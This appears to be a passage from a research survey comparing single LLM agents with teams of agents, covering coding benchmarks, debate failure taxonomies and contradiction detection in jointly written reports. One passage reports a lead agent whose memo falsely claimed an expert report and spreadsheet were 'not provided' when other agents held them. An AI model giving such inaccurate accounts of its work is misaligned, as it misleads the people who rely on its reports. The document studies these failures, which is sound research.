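One subagent wrote a function that returns a file's permissions as an integer. The test writer expected a string of characters such as "755", the three-digit form programmers often use. It means that the owner can read, change and run the file, while everyone else can only read and run it. Either choice is sensible, but Python doesn't treat the integer 755 and the string "755" as equal. The integer could also be 493, because the operating system stores permissions as a number in base eight, and 755 in base eight is 493 in decimal. The test writer had also guessed wrong about some functions' inputs. The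 first test of the combined code produced nine failures, and the main agent had to reconcile the functions with the tests.

#### Why the counts don't measure harm

The missing module and the mismatched permissions each count as one instance, although the missing module left the package useless and the mismatched permissions required some repairs. Some of the 804 instances did no damage to the final program. In one, Claude Code had already finished translating a package called hopscotch-map when it began a ten-minute wait for a subagent it no longer needed. The deadline ended the run, but the translation passed all 39 tests.

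The 0.6% for missing interface agreements is a share of the coordination failures that annotators noticed, and an interface mismatch is easiest to notice when it makes a test fail. The figure therefore doesn't show that interfaces hardly matter. It also can't confirm Xia and colleagues' finding that such conflicts were rare between changes from Django's history, because their figure is a share of runs.

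### Agents that debate instead of dividing the work

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied a different arrangement, in which all the agents work on the same question. Typically, three to seven agents answer independently, then see one another's answers and can revise their own for up to five rounds. The agents ran on open-weight models, most of them fairly small.

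The researchers used language models to build a taxonomy of errors from 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. Its six broad categories are reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. The researchers then had three annotators who hadn't seen the taxonomy read each of 200 failed debates and describe what had gone wrong. Of the errors the annotators described, 93.4% matched one of the taxonomy's specific labels.

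Failures of recovery appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates, and failures of consensus in 83.4%. The recovery figure is less informative than it looks, because a debate that still ends with a wrong answer after several rounds has almost by definition failed to recover.

A comparison with 500 debates that ended correctly is more useful. Of these, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, so someone studying only the failures could easily have blamed these errors for outcomes they don't predict. Agreeing too early was much more common in debates that failed (71% against 20%), and so was sticking to a wrong understanding of the question after a correction (60% against 8%). Part of the difference comes from the method, however, because the model that labelled the failed debates was told they had failed, while the one that labelled the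 successes wasn't told the outcome. Pitre and colleagues therefore rely only on the large gaps.

When a minority of agents started with the right answer, they failed to change the group's answer more often (13.5% of debates) than they succeeded (5.8%). Going from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, but letting agents look up evidence did. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, looking up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. This fits Heng's argument that discussion can't supply a fact that no agent has observed.

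### Comparing the taxonomies

The three sets of percentages can't be compared directly to rank failures, because they are percentages of different things. MAST's are shares of all labels and Li and colleagues' are shares of coordination failures, so each set adds up to 100%. Pitre and colleagues give the share of failed debates that contain each error, and most of those debates contain several, so their percentages add up to more than 100%.

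The arrangement also determines which failures can happen. Debating agents have no shared files to overwrite, and subagents writing different modules have little opportunity to agree on a wrong answer. None of MAST's 14 modes describes work that nobody was assigned, the failure that destroyed the "verifiers" package. Verification accounts for 23.5% of MAST's labels, whereas unchecked completion and late merging together make up 3.1% of Li and colleagues' instances. Li and colleagues counted only coordination failures, so the difference isn't evidence that newer agents check their work better. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) concludes that developers should derive each system's failure types from its own traces, since no other system has the same tools, roles and subject matter. That is sensible for debugging, but it would make systems even harder to compare.

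A failure category that one team applies consistently may be much less clear to another. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software backgrounds practised on examples, then labelled failures using only four categories derived from MAST. Their agreement on the main category of each failure was 0.62, measured with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. A fourth annotator then set the final labels and could overrule the other three. MAST's annotators reached 0.88, but on different traces, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

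Even a label that everyone agrees on may describe only how the failure looked at the end. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs back to the first error that led to the failure. MAST's label "incorrect verification" fitted 44 of them. In 16 of these, the trouble began with a wrong decision, in another 16 with an invented fact, and in six with a garbled handoff that left the agents working on the wrong task. These need different remedies, since checking the source of every fact wouldn't help a verifier that has the wrong question. A language model did all the annotation, and the researchers have no measure of how far people would agree with it, so the exact numbers are uncertain. (Naming the agent at fault in a particular run is harder still.)

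Wang and colleagues also found that 68 of the 95 traces contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in seven of them. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its context and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. More communication might not have helped much in those 60 runs, because an agent already had the information.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had private files and acted for a different person or organisation. Lead agents often contacted nobody unless the task named the agent that held a missing document. One lead, working on an antitrust case, listed an expert's report and a spreadsheet as "not reviewed because not provided", although other agents in its directory had both. Someone who read only the finished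 memo would have no reason to doubt that statement. The researchers knew it was false because they had records of which agent held each file and which agents the lead had contacted. They found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source.

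## Controlled comparisons of one agent with several

Li and colleagues compared the same coding agents with and without subagents in 2,124 runs. Other controlled experiments vary how the agents divide the work, what information each has and how much they spend.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

The single agent and the team need the same task, model, tools and scoring. Time and cost are harder to equalise together, because four agents working for an hour use roughly four times as much computing as one. A researcher can compare scores after equal time or after equal spending, and the team can do better on one comparison and worse on the other. Equal time matters to a customer in a hurry, while equal spending shows whether a single agent could have made better use of the money.

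What each agent has read also matters. In some experiments, a lead agent reads the whole request and decides how to divide it. In others, each agent reads half the request, and the researchers compare the pair with a single agent that has read all of it. If the pair does worse, the cause may be the divided information rather than the number of agents. The second design fairly tests a system in which no instance sees everything, but it provides little evidence of what a well-informed lead could do with subagents.

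### Two features in one program

*CooperBench*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Stanford University and the software company SAP, contains 652 tasks in 12 open-source programs. Each task asks for two compatible features that involve the same code. To confirm that the features were compatible, the researchers wrote one solution containing all the features proposed for each version of a program and checked that it passed every test. When they solved the features separately, the two solutions conflicted in 77.3% of tasks.

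Each agent reads the description of its own feature, works in its own copy of the code, and can message the other agent at any time. When both have finished, Git, the standard tool for combining changes to code, tries to merge their work, and a small model resolves trivial conflicts such as differences in indentation. If a conflict remains, the pair fails. Otherwise, the merged program must pass all the tests for both features. In the solo comparison, one agent gets both descriptions.

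Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent handling both features. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent also added a feature, some decline would be expected because more features had to work. A 68.6% success rate for two independent features implies about 83% for each, so three would all work 57% of the time and four 47% of the time, well above the measured rates.

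#### Why messages didn't help

Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. This reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly change how often the pairs succeeded.

A merge conflict arises when two agents change the same lines, so they can avoid one by agreeing who edits what. Pairs whose first message contained a plan had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the others. But to pass the tests, the code must also behave correctly. In one run, two agents divided up the line numbers successfully and still failed because they hadn't discussed which parameter values to use. The writers of the bus report could likewise agree who covers charging and who covers purchases without agreeing how many buses there are.

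Agents also disregarded each other's messages. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an agent warning its partner that their changes would conflict if they both added a certain section. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part. The *CooperBench* researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 42% to an agent acting as if its partner's announced work didn't exist, 32% to agents not doing what they had promised, and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

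### Later scores on the same tasks

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are 2025 models. In May 2026 the benchmark's developers ran the full set again with GPT-5.5, and CooperBench (2026) gives these results:

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal agents who can copy each other's code | 329 of 645 (51%) | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 362 of 652 (56%) | 3 min 50 s |
| A lead and a member with a task list and shared files | 390 of 636 (61%) | 4 min 23 s |

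The gap between two equal agents and a single agent has shrunk to five percentage points, and a team with a lead does better than either. The team's extra time goes into combining the work. After the member finishes, the lead spends a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds adding the member's code to its own and rerunning the tests. When two agents are equal, neither is assigned to do this. In 32% of their tasks, they copied so much from each other that they submitted identical code, sometimes with one of the features missing.

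Part of the improvement comes from letting agents see each other's code. CooperBench found that, on 50 of the tasks, two agents that could only send messages solved 13, a single agent solved 24, two agents with shared code solved 28, and a team with a lead solved 31. Having a lead was not enough by itself, since the team solved only 15 without its shared files and 20 without its task list.

These rankings also depend on the program that runs the model. The agents above ran in Codex. When CooperBench (2026) ran GPT-5.5 in a simpler program called mini-SWE-agent, one agent solved 28 of 50 tasks, two agents with shared code solved 20 of 48, and a team with a lead solved 29 of 50. The team's one-task advantage over the single agent is too small to show that the lead helped.

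Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark in *Relic* and excluded 183 of its 652 tasks as broken. On the remaining 469, the score of the two equal agents rises to 59.1%, and the best version of the team with a lead reaches 74.4%. The original 25% is probably too low as well, but the comparison with a single agent should be less affected because the single agent and the pair faced the same broken tasks.

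Du and colleagues' system turns past clashes between agents into rules that the surrounding program enforces, such as requiring a current test result before an agent merges an interface change. It solved 79.1% of the 469 tasks. On 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, it solved 28, a single agent 26, and two ordinary equal agents 13. The difference between 28 and 26 could be chance. The drop from 26 to 13 is as steep as the one in the original study, even though the model is newer.

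### Changes that pass alone and fail together

A more recent benchmark better isolates the point where separate agents' work has to fit together. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents 155 pairs of requests that two developers might separately give to their own agents.

In 70 "complementary" pairs, the two pieces of code have to work together. One agent may write a lookup function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary. Git merges the two without reporting a conflict, but the program doesn't work. In the other 85 pairs, which the researchers call "contradictory", both requests require changing the same piece of code. One developer might want a list sorted ignoring capitalization and the other an option to reverse the order. A single line can do both, but two agents that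 each rewrite that line will usually satisfy only one developer.

| Claude Opus 4.8 | Complementary | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 86% | 62% |
| Two agents unaware of each other | 57% | 16% |

Each agent's change usually passed the tests for its own request, so most of the difference arose when the changes were combined. Telling the agents about each other had no significant effect. Letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss and used more tokens. The agents mostly discussed the right things, but they read messages too late, or agreed on a design and then built something else. When they took turns on the same code, they succeeded in about half the cases of both kinds.

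The researchers kept only pairs in which the shared code caused a problem. For the contradictory pairs, they checked that simply merging two correct solutions would fail. The percentages therefore measure how well agents handle difficult overlaps in their work, not how often they meet them. The same is true of Xia and colleagues' results on the conflicts they constructed in Django.

### Building whole programs

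In these coding tests, researchers decide how to split the work, whereas products such as Codex leave that to the lead agent, which has read the whole request. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested letting the lead agent decide, using 30 randomly drawn tasks from each of NL2Repo and ProgramBench. The researchers saved the unfinished program every five minutes and ran the hidden tests on each version, so they could compare scores at any time or cost.

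| Without → with subagents | Tests passed | Cost per run | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% → 70.6% | $3.02 → $11.56 | 26.6 → 19.3 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% → 77.4% | $5.69 → $18.32 | 39.3 → 40.2 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% → 71.0% | $1.77 → $5.52 | 18.0 → 24.0 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% → 84.2% | $5.50 → $14.30 | 60.8 → 52.4 |

Subagents raised the final score by about 1 to 5 percentage points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, a single agent did as well as a team with subagents, or better. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent passed 67.6% of the tests after spending $3, when the team still had no working program.

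Even the small gains are uncertain. Two runs of the same arrangement on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, and on 10 of the 30 tasks the other arrangement scored higher when the researchers repeated the comparison. More than half of the 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol comes from one task, on which the single agent scored 13.0% and the team 87.7%.

The team's speed advantage depended on how soon the parts had to work together. After five minutes on NL2Repo, the team passed 47.2% of the tests and the single agent 16.9%. NL2Repo tests call each module separately, so a subagent's module can pass before the others exist. ProgramBench tests run the whole program, so none can pass until an agent has written the file that connects the modules. Lead agents got to that file after a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 for single agents, and the team's early advantage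 disappeared.

#### The instruction that replaced most of the team

Lyu and colleagues then examined 16 hard ProgramBench tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored an average of 8.8 points higher with subagents. They suspected that single agents were stopping too soon. On skeema, a database tool, the single agent's own tests had never connected to a database.

They therefore gave a single agent one extra instruction. It was to try every command of the working copy that ProgramBench provides and record the results before writing anything, then check its own program against those results before finishing. This raised the average score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%, while subagents raised the cost by 275%. On atlas, a tool for managing database structure, the single agent passed 47% of the tests, the team 77% and the single agent with the extra instruction 75%.

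Large improvements on a few tasks account for much of that average. The median gain was only 1.3 points from the instruction and 4.9 from subagents, so the instruction didn't substitute for subagents on every task. It also did little for newer models. The average score rose by 0.8 points with GPT-6 Sol and fell by 1.5 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

The average gain from subagents shrank too, from 8.8 points to 6.0 and then 2.8. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% of the tests on atlas by itself, and subagents added only 2 points. Lyu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to newer single agents checking their work for longer before they stop. I'm cautious about the trend, though.

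 On the ten hard tasks in the random ProgramBench sample, the median gain grew with each generation, from 2.0 points to 5.6 and 8.4.

A smaller test with Claude Opus 5.5 gave similar results. On ten ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised the average score from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost. On ten NL2Repo tasks, the average score fell from 94.4% to 90.5%, because on one task the team left out helper code that the tests needed.

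#### Where division into modules breaks the code

Lyu and colleagues kept agents working for hours on three hard tasks to see what happens when neither a single agent nor a team can stop early. On delta, a program that displays the differences between files, the team finished clearly ahead, even at equal cost. GPT-5.6 Sol working alone put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team wrote 22 files. Smaller modules may have made the program easier to improve, but the researchers observed this connection without testing it.

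Part of the benefit of subagents comes from starting with an empty context. When the researchers cleared a single agent's conversation every three hours and let it continue from its own code, it progressed faster in the first hour than an agent that kept its conversation. For the same money, a new team starting from the same code did no better than the agent whose conversation was cleared.

Problems arose where modules depended on one another. Typically, an agent edited code that all inputs pass through, often by adding an error check, and the program then rejected valid inputs to some other feature. On solar, a compiler, the lead agent added a check that rejected any text string followed by a line break. Every import line contains such a string, so the compiler rejected them all. The lead ran 27 tests afterwards, but all of them used one-line programs, so none revealed the mistake.

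Single agents also made this kind of mistake, which accounted for 15 of the 27 breakages that the researchers could explain in single-agent runs and 15 of the 22 in team runs. But the teams' breakages caused more tests to fail, and 2 of 30 team runs ended with a program that didn't build, compared with none of the 38 single-agent runs.

The clearest coordination failure came from an extra run on Lua, a programming language. The lead wrote the core of the interpreter and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's call stack, its record of which functions are currently running, but no agent provided that access. Of the 76 tests that the single agent passed and the team failed, 69 needed it. This was the same kind of gap as the missing module in the "verifiers" package.

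### Swarms of up to 80 agents

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tried much larger groups in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), giving between 10 and 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. To change the shared code, an agent had to open a pull request, a proposal that takes effect only when somebody merges it.

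The researchers measured the share of pull requests that had been merged by the end, and how much the agents worked on the same files. If an agent wrote a share *p*(*f*) of file *f*, other agents wrote 1 − *p*(*f*) of it. The agent's code sharing is the average of 1 − *p*(*f*) over its files, weighted by *p*(*f*):

sharing = Σ *p*(*f*)(1 − *p*(*f*)) / Σ *p*(*f*).

An agent that wrote 10% of each of two files scores 0.90, while an agent that wrote 90% of one and 10% of the other scores 0.18, because the file it wrote most of has the most weight in the average.

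Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but rarely combined their changes. Groups of 80 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and merged few of them. Many conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents had a high merge rate while also doing substantial work on the same files.

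A high merge rate can therefore mean that agents have learned to work together or that they have stopped trying. It is also a poor guide to the quality of the finished product. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace that no human player could follow. Groups with prescribed teams for programming, art direction and testing, and groups with a "CEO" who handed out assignments, did about as well as groups that organised themselves. There was no single-agent version, so the experiment can't show whether one agent would have built a better game.

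Anthropic compared coordinated agents with independent ones in a search for security flaws, a task where one agent's finding doesn't depend on another's. Working together through a shared forum, 45 Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the coordinated agents' findings were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the parts of the code that both searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

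### Splitting the facts of an easy problem

Large coding jobs make it hard to separate poor coordination from poor programming. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, used 32 small problems that a single agent can usually solve, such as finding a path through a maze or putting items in an order that satisfies several rules. In the paired version, two copies of a model each get part of the problem. Neither part is enough, so the copies have to exchange messages until one of them announces an answer. The "tax" is the difference in average score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

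tax = score of one agent with everything − score of two copies with a part each.

This can't be negative for ideal agents, because one agent with all the facts could do anything the pair could. Real models don't always make the best use of what they know, and the researchers found a few negative values.

The experiment covered 11 models, with 50 runs for each combination of model and problem. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score when copies worked together, and more capable models lost less. Every model lost the most on spatial problems. In these, the copies may use different starting points or directions for their coordinates, and one misread step spoils the rest of a path. The strongest models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may lose less.

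Failed conversations usually went wrong in more than one way. An agent stated something that neither part of the problem contained, didn't ask for a fact it lacked, or proposed an answer before anyone had put the two parts together. Its partner then accepted the answer without working it out again. Failing to combine the facts was the best single predictor of the drop in score. Instructions aimed at all four mistakes recovered a substantial part of the lost score, which suggests the models could already do the reasoning. Unlike the agents in Heng's hidden-event test, these pairs had every fact they needed.

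### Agents that work for different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams of agents, in which each user has a separate agent, with a single coordinator that serves every user. The 77 scenarios cover a shared computing budget, a full clinic calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for merging code before a deadline.

| Claude Opus 5 | Coordinator | Team with messages |
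|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Merge queue, share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, urgent patients booked and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

For group orders and bookings, the coordinator fulfilled the request that the researchers were tracking about twice as often as the teams did.

In the budget scenarios, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. Without messages, the Opus 5 team reached only 7% of the best possible value. In the clinic, however, where agents could read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%).

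When the researchers told the clinic's agents not to put off urgent patients and to act on information from other callers, the Opus 5 team's success rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The coordinator's runs didn't include those instructions, so this doesn't show that a team is better than an equally well-instructed coordinator.

These agents had different clients and no common document or program to finish, except for the code in the merge queue. The scores mostly measure how well agents share a scarce resource, and are relevant to joint writing mainly because often no agent set priorities for the whole team.

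### Separating clashes from missing work and extra cost

A team can score lower than a single agent because its members' work clashes, because nobody did some of the work, or because it ran out of time. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) identifies the clashes by counting a feature as lost to coordination if a single agent got it working and the team broke it. This happened in 7 of 28 pairs of features when agents worked in parallel and merged their code, but never when they took turns, each starting from the previous one's finished work. A lucky single-agent run could also make a feature look lost to coordination, but luck alone would probably have produced some of these losses in both arrangements.

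By that standard, the strongest evidence about coherence comes from Mediratta and colleagues, whose agents mostly succeeded separately but failed once their code was combined. In one of the later *CooperBench* runs, 22 of 50 tasks also failed after a merge without conflicts, for instance because the two agents had written different versions of the same helper function. Sun and colleagues' pairs show a related weakness, since they had all the facts but didn't put them together.

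Lyu and colleagues' averages are mostly about cost. A team that scores 3 points higher for nearly four times the price may have produced a more coherent program, or it may have checked more of it. The early lead on NL2Repo is a gain in speed, and Anthropic's merge rates measure how much work gets into the shared code. The missing connection in the Lua interpreter is different, because the program failed at a point where its parts join, and no agent had been asked to take responsibility for that join.

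Taking turns prevents some clashes but gives up the speed of parallel work. In *CooperAgents*, parallel agents succeeded on two of 14 closely connected pairs of features, while a single agent and agents taking turns each succeeded on five. Agents taking turns failed most often because the second agent broke the first one's feature. The developers then had the first agent leave behind a small test of its feature, which the second had to keep passing. Successes rose to eight, and in all three additional successes the first agent's feature now survived. On another 14 pairs, where the second agent had not been breaking anything, the test brought no improvement, and successes went from nine to eight.

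## Contradiction and repetition in jointly written prose

In *CooperAgents*, a small test protected the first agent's feature, but prose has no equivalent. If the city has 412 buses in one section and 380 in another, a person or a model has to read both passages and notice the contradiction.

### Measuring coherence without a test suite

The most direct measure is a count of contradictions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, built a tool for this called ConStory-Checker. A language model, o4-mini, reads a story with separate instructions for each of five kinds of error and picks out passages that might conflict. It then compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For every contradiction it has to quote the text, record the positions and explain the conflict, so a person can check the result. Longer stories offer more chances for error,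 so the researchers report a density:

density = errors / (words / 10,000).

A 9,000-word report with two contradictions would have a density of about 2.2 per 10,000 words. ConStory-Checker compares passages in pairs, so it can miss a conflict that involves three figures.

The other common method is to ask a model or a person which of two reports is better organised or easier to read. This can pick up repetition and abrupt changes of style, which a count of contradictions mostly misses. But readers may well prefer a report that contains a contradiction they didn't notice. Some researchers combine the two approaches. Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *TVIR*, have GPT-5.2 look for contradictions in a whole report and convert the number into a score out of 100. Their combined score for text quality agreed with human judgments on 70% of pairs of reports.

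### What automatic detectors miss

Researchers test contradiction detectors by planting contradictions in a text and counting how many the detector finds. Li, Guo and colleagues had a model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors. The detector ConStory-Checker found 550 of them, and 88% of its reports matched a planted error. It did best on factual details, finding 62.5% of the errors, and worst on narrative and style, finding 35%. The 88% may be too low, because any accidental contradiction it reported would have counted as a false alarm.

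Two professional web novelists read the same stories and found far fewer errors (17% according to the paper's text, 14% according to its table). They found less than 7% of the errors in factual details. But the researchers paid them $1 per story, and they finished all 200 in two days. At that pace they were skimming, and a careful editor would presumably do better.

False alarms are also a problem. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, gave GPT-4o 891 documents of about 37 sentences each, roughly half of which contained one contradictory sentence. The model flagged 76% of the inconsistent documents and 40% of the consistent ones. If one report in ten contained a contradiction, this detector would correctly flag 76 out of 1,000 reports and wrongly flag 360, so only about one flag in six would be right.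 When asked to reconsider its answers, the model flagged 67% of the inconsistent documents and 14% of the consistent ones, which would make about one flag in three right at the same rate of contradictions.

A flag is also of little use if it points to the wrong sentence. GPT-4o named the planted sentence in 54% of the inconsistent documents. Deleting the sentences it had named and asking again, until it found no more, raised this to 63%, but the model then listed more than six sentences per correctly flagged document. A further step shortened the list to 2.3 sentences and lowered the success rate to 57%.

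*Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) suggests which contradictions are hard to find. Its memory system, MOSAIC, caught 66% of 50 errors planted in guidelines on high blood pressure, while six other systems caught between 2% and 14%. About 40% of MOSAIC's misses were numerical errors in which both values were plausible. The two counts of the city's buses are similar, since 412 and 380 are each plausible. Most of the other misses involved statements that the system had stored far apart.

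Contradictions within one document seem especially hard for models to detect. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), models detected them with 0.6% to 46% accuracy and did better on conflicts between two documents. *LegalWiz* (2025) reports that the best balance of precision and recall on legal documents came from combining a language model with a model trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another.

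GPT-4o and o4-mini are old models, so current ones probably have lower error rates, but length is still a difficulty. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) used a model to judge stories written by an early version of their system. The density of reported contradictions fell by about 40% when the stories grew from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and by about 40% again at 100,000. They attribute this to the judge failing to list every contradiction in a long text, since the writing hadn't improved. Their solution is to let the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words. An editor agent that reads a long joint report in one go may also miss contradictions.

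### How often one writer contradicts itself

Some of the contradictions in a joint report would have been there anyway. ConStory-Bench, which Li, Guo and colleagues published in March 2026 along with their checker, provides a baseline. It consists of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. GPT-5 had 0.11 errors per 10,000 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.31 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.52, while the weakest recent models had more than 3. Sonnet 4.5's stories had an average of 0.37 detected errors each. If the checker performs as well on natural errors as on planted ones, the true figure is about

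0.37 × 0.884 / 0.550 ≈ 0.6 errors per story.

The researchers divide errors into 19 types. The most common are errors in the timeline and in factual details, such as a person's appearance, name or age. In one story, a box of books is labeled "Donations - 1983", but a character recalls her grandmother giving them away in the late 1970s. Some contradictions in fiction are deliberate, such as a twist at the end, and the checker can't distinguish these from mistakes.

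For seven of the error types, the researchers also recorded where in the story the errors occurred. In six of them, the story established a fact 20% to 24% of the way through, on average, and contradicted it 34% to 49% of the way through. The average gap was between 23% and 31% of the story, or roughly 2,100 to 2,800 words in a story of 9,000. The seventh type, a confused narrative perspective such as a switch from "I" to "he", had a gap of under 5%. A model that writes a story in one go has all of its earlier text in context, so these errors show that a model can have access to a fact and still contradict it.

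Wan and Chen's results make the baseline harder to interpret, because they used the same error types on newer models and found far higher densities. GPT-5.6 Luna, writing a 10,000-word story in a single call, scored 5.4 on ConStory-Bench's version of the measure, almost fifty times GPT-5's score. A newer model is unlikely to be fifty times less consistent, so most of the difference probably comes from how the two teams ran the evaluation. Densities are therefore comparable only within one study.

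Wan and Chen compared stories written in one call with stories written chapter by chapter. The chapter-by-chapter systems differ in how they carry information from one chapter to the next.

| Contradictions per 10,000 words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Whole story in one call | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| Chapters, with facts retrieved from a database (DOME) | 16.8 | 11.4 |
| Chapters, with a compressed history (StoryWriter) | 11.8 | 7.7 |
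| Chapters, with a running summary | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Chapters, with a structured record (NSTAgent) | 6.4 | 6.8 |

NSTAgent is Wan and Chen's own system. The model starts each chapter without the text of earlier ones, rather like a section writer in a joint report. It gets the outline and a record of each character's current situation, past events that the outline doesn't mention, and plot setups not yet resolved. It can search earlier chapters, and it updates the record after finishing each chapter. So with the same model, dividing the writing nearly doubled the contradictions in one case and cut them by almost a third in another. However, all of these systems write chapters in order, and parallel writers would have no record of one another's choices.

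### CogGen's approach to conflicts between sections

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CogGen*, published in April, describe a system that keeps parallel writing but handles conflicts centrally. It works as follows:

1. A planner searches the web, collects shared notes and writes an outline.
2. Each section writer gets a frozen copy of the outline and notes. It searches for more evidence, which the other writers can't see, and plans its section.
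3. The system compares the plans, removes overlaps and adjusts the boundaries between sections.
4. The writers draft their sections in parallel. A reviewer checks each section as it develops, but no writer may change the outline or another section.
5. When every section is finished, the reviewer reads the whole draft and gathers the conflicts between sections into one set of comments.
6. The planner uses the comments to revise the outline, and the writers work from the new version.
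7. The system accepts the revision only if the reviewer's quality score rises by at least a fixed amount.

#### Why repairing one section at a time can fail

Tian and colleagues designed it this way to avoid what they call contextual oscillation. Suppose the purchasing section uses 412 buses, the charging section uses 380, and the budget section multiplies the price of a bus by 412. The charging section conflicts with both of the others, so the report has two clashes. An agent that sees only the first two sections might change the purchasing figure to 380. This resolves the clash it was asked to fix, but the purchasing section now conflicts with the budget, so the report still has two clashes. If another agent then changes the purchasing figure back to match the budget, the original clash returns.

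Repairing both sections at once can also fail. If each writer learns that its number differs from the other's, the two may swap numbers and still disagree. A reviewer that sees all three sections can choose one figure and send it to every writer. In CogGen, this choice has to go into the outline, so the method works best when the outline specifies the fleet size as well as the topics to cover.

The last step also ensures that revision ends. If the quality score can't exceed some maximum *Q*(max), the first draft scores *Q*(0), and each accepted revision adds at least ε, then

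number of accepted revisions ≤ (*Q*(max) − *Q*(0))/ε.

This does not show whether the final report is coherent, because a contradiction that the reviewer misses never reaches the planner. Tian and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's scores are noisy, so in practice the rule is a useful heuristic but not a guarantee.

#### What the ablations measured

Tian and colleagues removed parts of CogGen to see what each contributed. They had GPT-5 compare reports from the reduced versions with reports from the full system on 40 topics, using a scale on which 0.5 means equally good. Without the reviewer-driven revision of the outline, CogGen scored 0.461 for organisation and 0.455 for depth. GPT-4.1 working alone with a search tool scored 0.472 and 0.408. Parallel writing without the revision loop thus produced deeper reports than one model did, but slightly less well organised ones, though the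 difference in organisation is small enough that it could be noise.

None of these scores counts contradictions. The reduced version also had no revision loop, so the experiment can't show whether collecting conflicts first works better than repairing them one by one. The argument about oscillation is therefore plausible but untested. A test would use the same writers and reviewer and change only the order of repairs.

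### A shared record in a security assessment

In *An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) first used a single model to assess a small organisation's security from a questionnaire. On page four, the model rated the likelihood of a threat as "High", although two pages earlier it had called the related weakness "adequately mitigated". Its recommendations also did not account for budget limits it had noted at the start. The researchers moved to several agents because of these contradictions.

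Their replacement has six agents, which profile the organisation, model threats, assess existing protections, score risks, recommend measures and write the report. At first, each agent passed its output only to the next. The organisation's profile was lost before it reached the recommendation agent, which then suggested measures the organisation clearly couldn't take. The researchers then gave every agent access to one shared record, where each adds its findings under fixed headings. They say this improved quality more than anything else they tried. The last agent also looks for contradictions, such as a risk that is rated high in one section but treated as minor in the recommendations.

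Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run a controlled ablation. They saw the reports improve as they changed the system, so better instructions or the final check for contradictions could account for some of the gain. Their formal evaluation doesn't show what caused the gain, because it compared the system's risk assessments with those of human experts and didn't test whether reports contradicted themselves. On a real healthcare company with 15 employees, the system's severity ratings matched those of three experts in 18 of 21 cases, and it identified 12 of the 13 risks that any of them had raised.

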